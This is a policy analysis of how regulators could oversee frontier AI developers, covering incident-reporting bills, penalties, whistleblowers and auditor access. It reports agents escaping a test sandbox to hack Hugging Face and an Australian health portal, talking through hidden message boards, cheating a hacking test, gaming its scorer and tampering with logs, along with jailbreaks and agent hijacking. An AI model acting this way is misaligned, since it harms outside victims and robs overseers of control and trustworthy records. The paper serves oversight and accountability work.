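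The agency would therefore need the definition of a task, the instructions and model version used for rating, and a random sample of the underlying records. About 820 tasks would be enough to estimate a share of 26% to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence. Human examiners could rate the same tasks and compare their ratings with the company's. The agency should draw the sample, because a company that chose it could leave out awkward cases.

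Independent rating would matter more once a law attached consequences to the number. Today, a company that sells AI may benefit from showing how much its product can do, but if a new restriction began at 50%, it would have a reason to rate its AI's contribution lower.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced after the July breakout, would give government evaluators some of this. They could ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven development, including the estimates and methods for work done without human review. The bill would also have the government test directly whether a model can carry out AI research by itself. But evaluators would request the figures under the existing testing agreements, which are voluntary, and the office's summary of the bill does not mention raw data.

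The Institute for Security and Technology points out a more basic problem, which is that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. A duty to monitor it cannot bind anyone until it is defined. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* claims that early signs of it are already visible, but would leave the government to work out how to measure it. The Institute is right that a law could not sensibly ban "excessive self-improvement" today. But even without an agreed definition, an agency could start by collecting simpler facts, such as how much compute agents use and how much of their work people check.

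An agency would need more precise information to carry out proposals to slow this research. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* suggests identifying the automated research most likely to cause severe harm and setting thresholds for it. If a company passed one, the government would encourage it to move resources to other work, such as spreading the benefits of existing AI. Amodei's November essay proposed a "speed limit" that would bar companies from using their most advanced models to improve the capabilities of later ones. To enforce it, an agency would have to know which model did which job and decide whether fixing a bug in the training software counts as improving capabilities.

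### Release and later changes

In December the agency decides whether the company's safety report is good enough or, under a licensing law, whether to allow the release. The report should identify the tests, who ran them, how long they took, which results were bad and what the company did about them. It should also show that the released model is the one the testers examined. The company can do this easily with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if even one weight changes.

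In its critique of OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that a general duty to publish a report is too loose. The company would write the report and decide what to black out for security or commercial reasons, and those reasons could cover almost anything. The annual audit would not solve this, because it would not check whether the report was complete. The Institute wants the law to specify what the report must contain, when it is due and where to file it. It also wants the regulator to receive a confidential, unredacted copy, and someone to settle disputes about what the company may redact.

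The current federal arrangement is much looser. CBS News reported in September that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of voluntary pre-release reviews, or even say whether a review took place. OpenAI's Sam Altman volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

After release, the agency must decide which changes are large enough to need a new review. A company may update a model every few weeks, and most updates are harmless. But the danger can grow even if the weights stay the same, for example if the company lets the model browse the internet, work unsupervised for days or answer questions it used to refuse.

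One workable rule would be to run a short, fixed set of tests after every update, and to require a review if the scores rise by more than a set margin, if the company weakens a safeguard or if it gives the model a new kind of tool. The scores should be compared with those of the last version the agency reviewed. Suppose each update raises the model's score on a dangerous skill by 3% and the margin is 10%. If the company compares each version only with the one before it, the scores never trigger a review, although ten updates raise the score by 34%. If it compares each version with the last one reviewed, the fourth update triggers a review.

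### Misuse by customers

A company can see how customers use a model that runs on its own servers. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had shut down several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News. Only Anthropic could have noticed these attempts, and without its report the public might never have heard of them.

An agency can track overall patterns of misuse without seeing customers' conversations. It could ask the developer how many accounts it has closed for each kind of misuse, what methods people used to get around safeguards, and how long it took to notice the misuse. This information would help the agency judge whether safeguards are becoming less effective and whether to warn other developers.

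A central agency could also notice patterns that a single company can't. Someone planning an attack might put a few innocent-looking questions to each of three companies' models. No company would see enough to be alarmed, but the agency might spot the pattern if all three described suspicious activity in the same way. To avoid treating ordinary biology students as suspects, the agency should start by comparing cases that a developer already considers serious. Developers would also need to file an incident report for urgent cases rather than wait for the next quarterly filing.

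### Open weights

If the company publishes the weights in December, the agency has to make its main decision before then, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model a little more, so tests with the safeguards in place reveal little about what a determined user could do with it. The company should therefore test the model with its safeguards removed and with extra training in the dangerous skill, and report both results.

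After publication, the agency can download the model and test it for as long as it likes without asking the developer. It can learn more about the model than before but much less about how people use it, because thousands of private machines may be running copies.

American officials already have this problem with Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent, DoorDash sends some internal tasks through Moonshot AI's Kimi, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Two House committee chairs wrote to all three companies to investigate. The administration is considering whether to require American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use.

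A website notice would identify large businesses that follow the law, but it would not reveal a criminal's copy or how much a business had changed the model. Changes matter because a company that retrains an open model, as happened with Composer 2, may create something the original developer never tested. A useful disclosure rule would apply to modified models from any country and require companies that make large changes to describe what they added.

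The agency could gather some evidence about everyone else. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter publish data on which models their customers use, and in October 2026 the three most popular models on OpenRouter were Chinese. People also often post modified versions of models online. But these sources are incomplete, and the most dangerous users have the strongest reasons to avoid appearing in them.

### How often should developers report?

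The table sets out a reporting schedule that would support these decisions.

| Stage | Evidence | Reporting interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Capability forecast, tests of saved copies, security of weights, conditions for pausing | Before the run, then monthly until it ends |
| Post-training | Types of environment and reward, outside connections, rates of cheating and deception | At the end, and when a new kind of danger arises |
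| Internal deployment | Model in use, its tasks and permissions, share of work checked | At first use, when permissions widen, and quarterly |
| AI used to build AI | Compute in autonomous work, human review rates, method and records for sampling | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change |
| Release | Safety report with an unredacted copy, hash of the tested model | Before release |
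| Modification | Comparison with the last reviewed version | Before each substantial change |
| Use after release | Misuse by type, failed safeguards | Quarterly |
| Open weights | Tests without safeguards and after extra training | Before publication; afterwards the agency must gather its own evidence |

Quarterly reports are a reasonable compromise for facts that change constantly. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, put the doubling time of AI capabilities in cybersecurity at five months. At that rate, those capabilities would grow about fivefold between annual reports and by about half between quarterly ones.

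The agency could manage the number of reports, because few companies train frontier models. A developer that carried out two four-month runs a year would file 12 reports on training and post-training, four quarterly reports each covering internal use, automated research and misuse, and perhaps 12 reports on releases and other changes. That makes 28 a year, or 140 for the five leading American developers, which is fewer than three a week. Even if all 15 companies that Commerce once thought might qualify had to report as often, the total would be about eight a week.

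The length of the reports is a more serious problem. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, has complained that annual reports can be far too long and full of insignificant detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026). Using AI to read them is only a partial solution, because some companies now write their filings so that AI models are likely to miss bad news, and AI developers would presumably be good at this. A developer could also hide an awkward fact in hundreds of pages of true but useless material, and the agency would have trouble proving that the developer did so deliberately.

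Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, put the quality of disclosure ahead of its frequency. They want clear definitions of what counts as important, so that companies report only what matters. For a frontier developer, this would mean filing short forms with fixed questions and keeping logs and transcripts in-house. ARI's blueprint has a similar division. Developers would have to keep internal records or face a penalty, and the regulator could examine those records if a filing raised doubts.

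A live feed of everything the agents do would be much worse than periodic reports. Anthropic already needs a noticeable share of its computing power to monitor its own agents, and Commerce's testing centre is small and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If a warning in the feed went unread, the developer could still truthfully say it had told the government.

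The developer's burden matters too. Fist and colleagues think any new rules should impose little burden, or bring clear benefits, even if the dangers of automated research never materialise. They also want to avoid putting more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage. A developer that tests thoroughly will have more problems to report, so an agency that only counted problems would favour careless developers. A careful developer would already collect most of the figures in the table for its own use, though drawing samples and preparing unredacted copies would be extra work.

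Short reports have one weakness: when no notice arrives, an agency cannot tell whether nothing has changed or the company forgot to report. Commerce's proposed rule of 2024 would have required companies with no relevant activity to confirm this every quarter, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The same confirmation could cover internal permissions and substantial changes to a model. It would take a few minutes to write, and an executive who signed a false one could not easily claim a misunderstanding.

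## Would developers report what goes wrong?

Some developers would report incidents, but probably late and not always. In July 2026 OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' part in the break-in on the day it found the evidence. That summer it also learned that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website, but took about four weeks to tell the Australians. No federal law set a deadline in either case. A law might have produced earlier reports, depending on its wording and on whether developers expected to lose more by hiding an incident than by reporting it.

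### The five parts of an incident duty

A law on incident reporting has to define a reportable event, specify what the developer must know before the reporting period begins, set a deadline, name a recipient and fix a penalty. A weakness in one part can undermine the others. A 24-hour deadline has no effect on events the definition leaves out, and even a broad definition achieves little if the developer can wait to report until it has finished investigating.

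The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act requires developers to report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer must report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

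The report must give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer can amend it later. Failing to report can cost up to $1 million, and each day counts as a new violation. The bill's predecessor allowed more time, with a general deadline of 15 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

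The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also gives companies 15 days after becoming aware of an incident to report it, in this case to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It covers interference with a lawful shutdown, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it also defines loss of control, as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That definition is very broad, but the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The penalty is up to $2 million a day.

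### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI described several earlier warnings.

On 26 May agents exploited Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages, to reach the internet. Around the same time an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had crashed Artifactory by overloading it, responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day and were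 taking data from Hugging Face's production systems by 11 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police, according to MyJoyOnline. OpenAI received a new alert on 19 July, connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and made it public on 21 July. The agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

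The FRONTIER Act's clause on loss of control fits this case best. The main model was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's commercial model at the time, so it was probably a frontier model too. It is harder to determine when the reporting period would have started. If the findings of 5 July were enough for a reasonable belief, the report would have been due on 8 July, more than two days before the agents took anything from Hugging Face. If only the evidence of 20 July was enough, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly.

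OpenAI could argue for the later date. On 5 July it knew that somebody had compromised an internal service, but it says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. However, the bill's test is which facts the developer has learned, and the responders had most of the relevant ones by 5 July. The earlier date seems the better reading, though a court could disagree as long as "loss of control" is undefined.

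For a report on 8 July to help, someone would also have had to read it quickly. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review developers' reports but sets no deadline, and its reporting section does not require anyone to warn likely victims.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency powers, because the break-in happened during a test. DHS could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and that the agents left that environment when they reached the internet. But the bill's testing exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

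The bill also covers only companies that offer the system to others, and OpenAI kept the main model for internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, so this condition might not have excluded the whole incident. Under the revenue test, a company must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this means nobody would have to report on a new model until the year after its release. DHS could correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions by rule.

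Excluding tests makes some sense, because a laboratory that provokes bad behaviour to study it should not have to report each time it succeeds. But the exclusion should end once the model affects a system outside the test, and a single sentence in the bill could set that limit.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Hugging Face noticed that somebody had attacked it. In the Medicare case, the victim noticed nothing.

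According to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an internal OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 19 June, Australian time, while researching medical spending. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

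That is 83 days after the breach if both dates are in the same time zone, or 84 if the breach is dated in American time and the email in Australian time. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of those days.

The email then sat in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials. A duty to report therefore needs a named recipient who is expecting the report.

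It is much less clear that this case would count as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act. One agent had gone beyond its research task, and nothing suggests that OpenAI couldn't have switched it off. If the case did count, the reporting period began on 12 August at the latest and the report was due by 15 August, 26 days before the email. At $1 million a day, the fine could have reached about $26 million.

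But the report would have gone to the Commerce Department, and the bill's reporting section would not have required OpenAI or Commerce to tell Australia. A more useful rule would also require the developer to notify the owner of any system its model had entered, wherever the owner was.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the deadline would have been 27 August. OpenAI said the breach occurred during the evaluation of an unreleased model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The bill would therefore probably have excluded the breach, both because it happened during a test and because OpenAI did not offer the model to others.

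OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the people affected, but had since learned to inform them even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The FRONTIER Act sensibly addresses this problem by letting a developer file what it knows within 72 hours and amend the report as it learns more.

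### What a developer should have known

OpenAI apparently did not know about the Medicare breach for up to eight weeks. If a reporting deadline is counted from when the developer actually learns of an incident, those weeks don't count, which gives an advantage to developers that barely monitor their agents.

Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act reportedly adds near misses and events that a developer should have known about. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Trahan had released only a section-by-section summary by 26 November, so the wording could still change.

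Requiring developers to report near misses as well could have made a large difference in the Hugging Face case. The forbidden internet access in May, the alert in June and the compromised service in early July could each have required a report before anyone outside OpenAI suffered harm.

Deciding what OpenAI should have known about Medicare is harder. Information Age reports that the company's retrospective review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 graphics processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. It would be unfair to say a reasonable developer should have spotted one break-in among billions of runs if no developer had a practical way to do so.

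The standard could tighten as monitoring improves. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find worrying behaviour. OpenAI says that if this system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the leading developers all adopt similar monitors, a regulator could reasonably expect them to know about anything those monitors would have caught.

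A duty to report near misses also needs a limit, because agents constantly try things that fail. One rule could require a report when an agent reaches an outside system without permission, uses credentials nobody gave it, or disables a monitor, even if no harm follows. The volume might be manageable. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, which is a lot for one company but few enough for an agency to read.

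The table applies each rule to the two cases. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (72 hours from reasonable belief) | Probably covered; due 8 July if the findings of 5 July were enough, otherwise 23 July | Doubtful; if covered, due by 15 August |
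| FRONTIER Act, revision as reported (adds near misses and what the developer should have known) | Covered, possibly from late May | Probably covered, but the start date is open to dispute |
| AI Kill Switch Act (15 days from awareness) | Probably excluded as a test; otherwise due by 4 August | Probably excluded as a test of an unreleased model; otherwise due by 27 August |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
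| What OpenAI did | Told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Emailed Services Australia on 10 September |

### When concealment pays

Even a well-drafted duty can fail if breaking it is cheap. For a company that cares only about money, concealment pays when:

gain from concealment > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a developer discovers a serious incident that nobody outside the company knows about, and reporting it would delay a product at a cost of $125 million. If the developer stays silent for 180 days and the agency then finds out, the developer owes $1 million a day, or $180 million. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is $36 million, far less than the cost of reporting. For fines alone to deter this developer, the chance of detection would have to reach about 69%, which is $125 million divided by $180 million.

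A larger fine would also work. With a 20% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $625 million, or about $3.5 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum of $2 million a day would lower the chance of detection needed to about 35%. A fine based on revenue, as in the European Union, could be more effective against the biggest companies. For a developer with annual revenue of $45 billion, a 3% fine is $1.35 billion. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is $270 million, which is more than the $125 million cost of delay.

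These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The first calculation assumes that the developer avoids the delay even if it is caught. If getting caught brings the same delay, the required chance of detection falls from 69% to 41%. The calculation also assumes that an honest report always causes a delay, but the FRONTIER Act's reporting section doesn't require a developer to pause after filing one. If a report had only a one-in-four chance of causing the delay, its expected cost would be about $31 million, less than the expected fine. An agency that usually responds to reports with questions and rarely stops work will probably receive more of them.

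Daily fines are smaller when the agency detects the concealment quickly, so a developer caught after 60 days would owe at most $60 million. Congress could add a fixed penalty for deliberate concealment, so that even one day of it would be expensive.

The chance of detection varies greatly. Hugging Face could see an intruder in its own systems, and when it investigated, it found the name of an OpenAI server. But Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. When the damage stays inside the company, a 69% chance of detection is unrealistic unless examiners or employees can tell the agency.

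### Reputation, lawsuits and prosecution

A developer caught hiding an incident also risks losing customers, government contracts and staff. If these losses would cost the hypothetical developer another $500 million, the expected cost of concealment rises to 20% of $680 million, or $136 million, and reporting becomes cheaper. But only the extra damage from the cover-up should count, because an incident can embarrass a company even if it reports promptly. Keeping reports confidential reduces that embarrassment and so lowers the cost of reporting.

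The risk of being sued gives a developer reasons both to report a break-in and to keep the report vague. A victim that doesn't know about a break-in can't change its passwords or fix the security flaw, so staying silent may increase the harm and the damages the developer later owes. But a written report can also give the victim's lawyers their best evidence.

The FRONTIER Act makes this worse by letting state attorneys general both receive incident reports and sue for violations. A developer's lawyers would have to treat every report as going to a possible opponent in court.

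Criminal penalties such as prison fall on the people who make the decisions, while fines mostly cost shareholders money. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission and concealing a crime after he hid a data breach. The judge gave him probation, but security managers across the industry noticed the case. Sullivan hid the breach during a federal investigation of Uber's security, so his conviction is a weaker warning to companies that no agency is investigating.

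The FRONTIER Act's reporting section provides only civil penalties. Its ban on misleading statements applies to transparency reports and does not mention incident reports. General federal law already makes it a crime to lie to an agency, which covers a false report but usually not a missing one. Congress could make deliberate concealment a crime while leaving honest mistakes to civil fines. If it also threatened to prosecute engineers for missing an incident, they might stop writing down their suspicions.

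### How developers have behaved so far

The calculation assumes a company that cares only about money, which doesn't quite fit OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI told Australia about a breach that Australia might never have found, though no American law required it to, and began reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. This is evidence that developers will sometimes report against their narrow financial interest. But OpenAI started looking only after the Hugging Face attack had put it under intense scrutiny, so its conduct may be weak evidence of what developers would do under less scrutiny.

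By contrast, OpenAI acknowledged another 2026 incident on 5 September, only after a news report had revealed it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). A swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a communally edited German wiki and used it as a message board. Fortune (2026) recounts that unnamed employees had told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff, which does not directly answer the accusation about executives.

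OpenAI also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing this kind of behaviour. That is fair, and a good legal definition would provide one, but the lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI waited for a journalist before disclosing it.

OpenAI invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates excluded the warnings of May and June and OpenAI's response after the attack. OpenAI described both in its own report, but readers have only the company's account of them.

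AI developers have a mixed record on earlier promises of openness. In 2023 and 2024, leading developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the companies scored zero. These scores can underrate a company that does the work without publishing it, particularly in security, where secrecy has some value.

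OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, but a year later it took four weeks to tell Australia about a breach it had already documented. A company's good record of publishing documents on its own schedule seems to be weak evidence that it will admit a failure quickly.

Even routine documents have come out late. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. A binding rule like the FRONTIER Act's, which requires the report by the time of release, would leave less room for argument about whether an experimental version counts as a release.

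### Employees who know

Most incidents inside a company have witnesses, and small changes in their willingness to speak can greatly change the chance of detection. Suppose ten employees know about the hypothetical developer's incident. If each has a 2% chance of telling the agency, the chance that at least one will is about 18%. Raising each employee's chance to 11% raises the total to about 69%, enough to deter the developer in the first calculation. This assumes that the employees decide independently, which is optimistic because colleagues share fears and often loyalties.

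According to the Trahan office's summary, the June 2026 draft would have banned retaliation against employees and contractors who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs.

The protection is reportedly missing from the FRONTIER Act that followed in July. The bill does let members of the public report incidents to the Under Secretary confidentially, and an employee could use that channel. But the Under Secretary must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public, so an employee would be risking their career with no guarantee that anyone would read the report.

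Other bills in Congress would fill the gap. Obernolte introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the American Leadership in AI Act, from April 2026, includes support for AI whistleblowers. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that no committee had yet amended or voted on either bill.

The June draft's whistleblower protection covered people who reported a *violation*. As long as "loss of control" has no definition, an engineer can't be sure whether keeping quiet about an escaped agent breaks the law, and could lose their job for reporting it if it doesn't. California's SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even without a violation, but it covers only staff whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who happens to see the agents' messages may not qualify. A federal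 law would be better if it protected any employee or contractor who reasonably believes that a reportable incident or a serious danger exists.

### Lessons from aviation

Protection can also apply to people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

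The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating a confidential reporting system. Pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has collected the reports and removed the names. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

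The system received roughly 5,000 reports a year at first and now receives around 100,000. Its effect on safety is harder to measure. The FAA says the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits a joint safety programme with the airlines, along with new aircraft and new rules. Confidential reports probably helped by revealing dangers before anyone died, but nobody can say how much of the fall they account for. The number of reports also doesn't measure how often a mistake happens, because people choose whether to file.

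AI law could follow aviation in separating the office that collects reports from the office that punishes. Employees could report near misses to a body outside Commerce. That body would remove names and warn other developers about the method an agent had used. Developers would still have to report serious incidents, just as aviation accidents fall outside the penalty waiver and go to investigators who can demand evidence.

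The AI Kill Switch Act would do a little to encourage reporting. Regulators setting a fine would have to consider whether the company had voluntarily reported the violation, and a minor violation that the company corrected within 30 days would not count. The bill would also exempt companies' non-public submissions from freedom of information laws. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section has no similar discount for a developer that comes forward late but voluntarily. By day 40, such a developer would already owe up to $37 million, and if nobody had noticed, it might see little reason to come forward.

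Aviation's approach would need changes because its waiver protects individual pilots, whereas the decision to hide an AI incident may come from a company with billions of dollars at stake. A full waiver for companies would let a careless developer escape punishment by reporting the incident, so it makes more sense to reduce the company's fine and fully protect the employee.

Anonymity is also harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. Thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake on the same approach, but only a handful of companies run frontier models. If a report described losing control of several hundred hacking agents, people in the industry could guess which company it was, even without the name. The collecting body could share the technical lesson at once and hold back the details that identify the developer, but a fuller description of what went wrong would still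 make the developer easier to guess.

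## What access would let an outsider check a developer's claims?

The access an outsider needs depends on the claim. Anyone with an account can check whether a product refuses a particular request, but finding out why an incident happened usually requires internal logs and conversations with staff. Developers control almost all of this deeper access. *Frontier AI Auditing* found in January 2026 that outsiders often could only query a model, and that the developer decided whether they got anything more.

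### Seven levels of access

Researchers usually divide access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, an outsider sends inputs to a model and studies the outputs. Grey-box and white-box access reveal more, but researchers disagree about how much. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes training data in white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* limits white-box access to the model itself (its weights, design and internal activity) and puts training data, source code and company documents in a separate "outside-the-box" category. A law that promised auditors "white-box access" could therefore leave them without any training records, so it would be safer for the law to list what auditors may see.

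The table gives such a list, roughly in order of how much the developer has to open up.

| Access | A claim it can check | A claim it can't check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Querying the released model | The product refuses a given set of dangerous requests | The model lacks the dangerous skill |
| Querying a version without safeguards | The model fails a given set of dangerous tasks | Customers can't get around the safeguards |
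| Reading the model's written reasoning | The model wrote down no plan to cheat on these tasks | The model never reasons about cheating without writing it down |
| Fine-tuning | A given amount of extra training doesn't bring out the skill | Nobody with more money or better data could bring it out |
| Examining weights and internal activity | The model in use is the one the testers examined | The company ran every test it had promised |
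| Reading training records, logs and messages | Testing lasted two weeks before staff got the model | Nobody raised concerns outside the recorded channels |
| Interviewing staff | The person who approved the release had seen the bad test results | The model never misbehaved without anyone noticing |

Querying a model is a better way to disprove a developer's claims than to confirm them. One successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail, but a thousand failed attacks may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompts. According to *AI Forensics*, an outside regulator that arrives after an incident can typically only query the model (black-box access) and needs the developer's cooperation to get more access.

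Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text can help an examiner tell whether a model failed a test because it couldn't do the task or because it was holding back. But the text can omit the model's real reasons, so finding no sign of cheating in it is weaker evidence than finding an explicit statement of cheating.

Access to fine-tuning matters because anyone who steals a model's weights, or downloads published ones, can fine-tune the model too. METR's staff tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while they worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes their conclusion that reliably judging the model's risky abilities would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

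An examiner who has the weights can also record the model's internal activity and look for patterns, such as one that appears whenever the model is being tested. Researchers call this interpretability. A pattern can have more than one explanation, so it is more useful as a reason to investigate further than as proof.

Records and interviews work best together. A log can show that somebody shortened a test from ten days to two, and the engineer who ran the test can explain why. The engineer may also know which of the developer's many logs are worth reading.

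The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining exactly what that means. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, and matches them to standards in the code such as "best practice" and "state of the art".

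### One claim at three levels

Suppose a developer claims that its new model does not help people attack the control systems of water-treatment plants. An auditor has 200 test tasks, such as finding a flaw in the software that runs a pump.

At first the auditor can only query the released model, which refuses or fails all 200 tasks. If the tasks are typical of what attackers would ask, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model would help with less than about 1.5% of such requests (3 divided by 200). If the rate were 1.5%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The auditor also can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or has it and refuses. The auditor can safely conclude only that the product usually resists requests like these.

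The developer then supplies a version without safeguards, which completes 30 tasks, or 15%. The model has some of the skill, so the claim now depends on the safeguards. It also depends on what people can do without the model. The model adds little if volunteers with a search engine complete 14% of the tasks, but a lot if they complete only 2%.

Finally, the auditor gets permission to fine-tune the model, read the training records and interview staff. After extra training on published examples, the model completes 90 tasks, or 45%. The records show that the developer's own team had reached 40% in May, and an engineer explains that the public claim came from a test of an earlier version. The auditor can now conclude that stolen weights would be useful to an attacker and that the developer should have known its claim was misleading. Querying the model could not have revealed the May result.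 The auditor still can't say how good the model could become, because somebody else might train it better.

### What outside testers have found

Government testers with fairly limited access have found serious flaws. In July 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI learn how the system worked, and it later attacked the released product. It found two new vulnerabilities, which it at first thought were useless to an attacker. When it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A successful attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. This is OpenAI's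 account of a test of its own product, though the flaws it describes reflect badly on the company.

In April 2026, experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning a method that gets past the model's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so it could not verify the fix itself. Transformer concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

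METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack went much deeper. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They could read the agents' transcripts and messages, which no outside test of the model would have revealed. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), reports that the agents developed a universal way to cheat on their hacking test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program, and also tried to tamper with logs.

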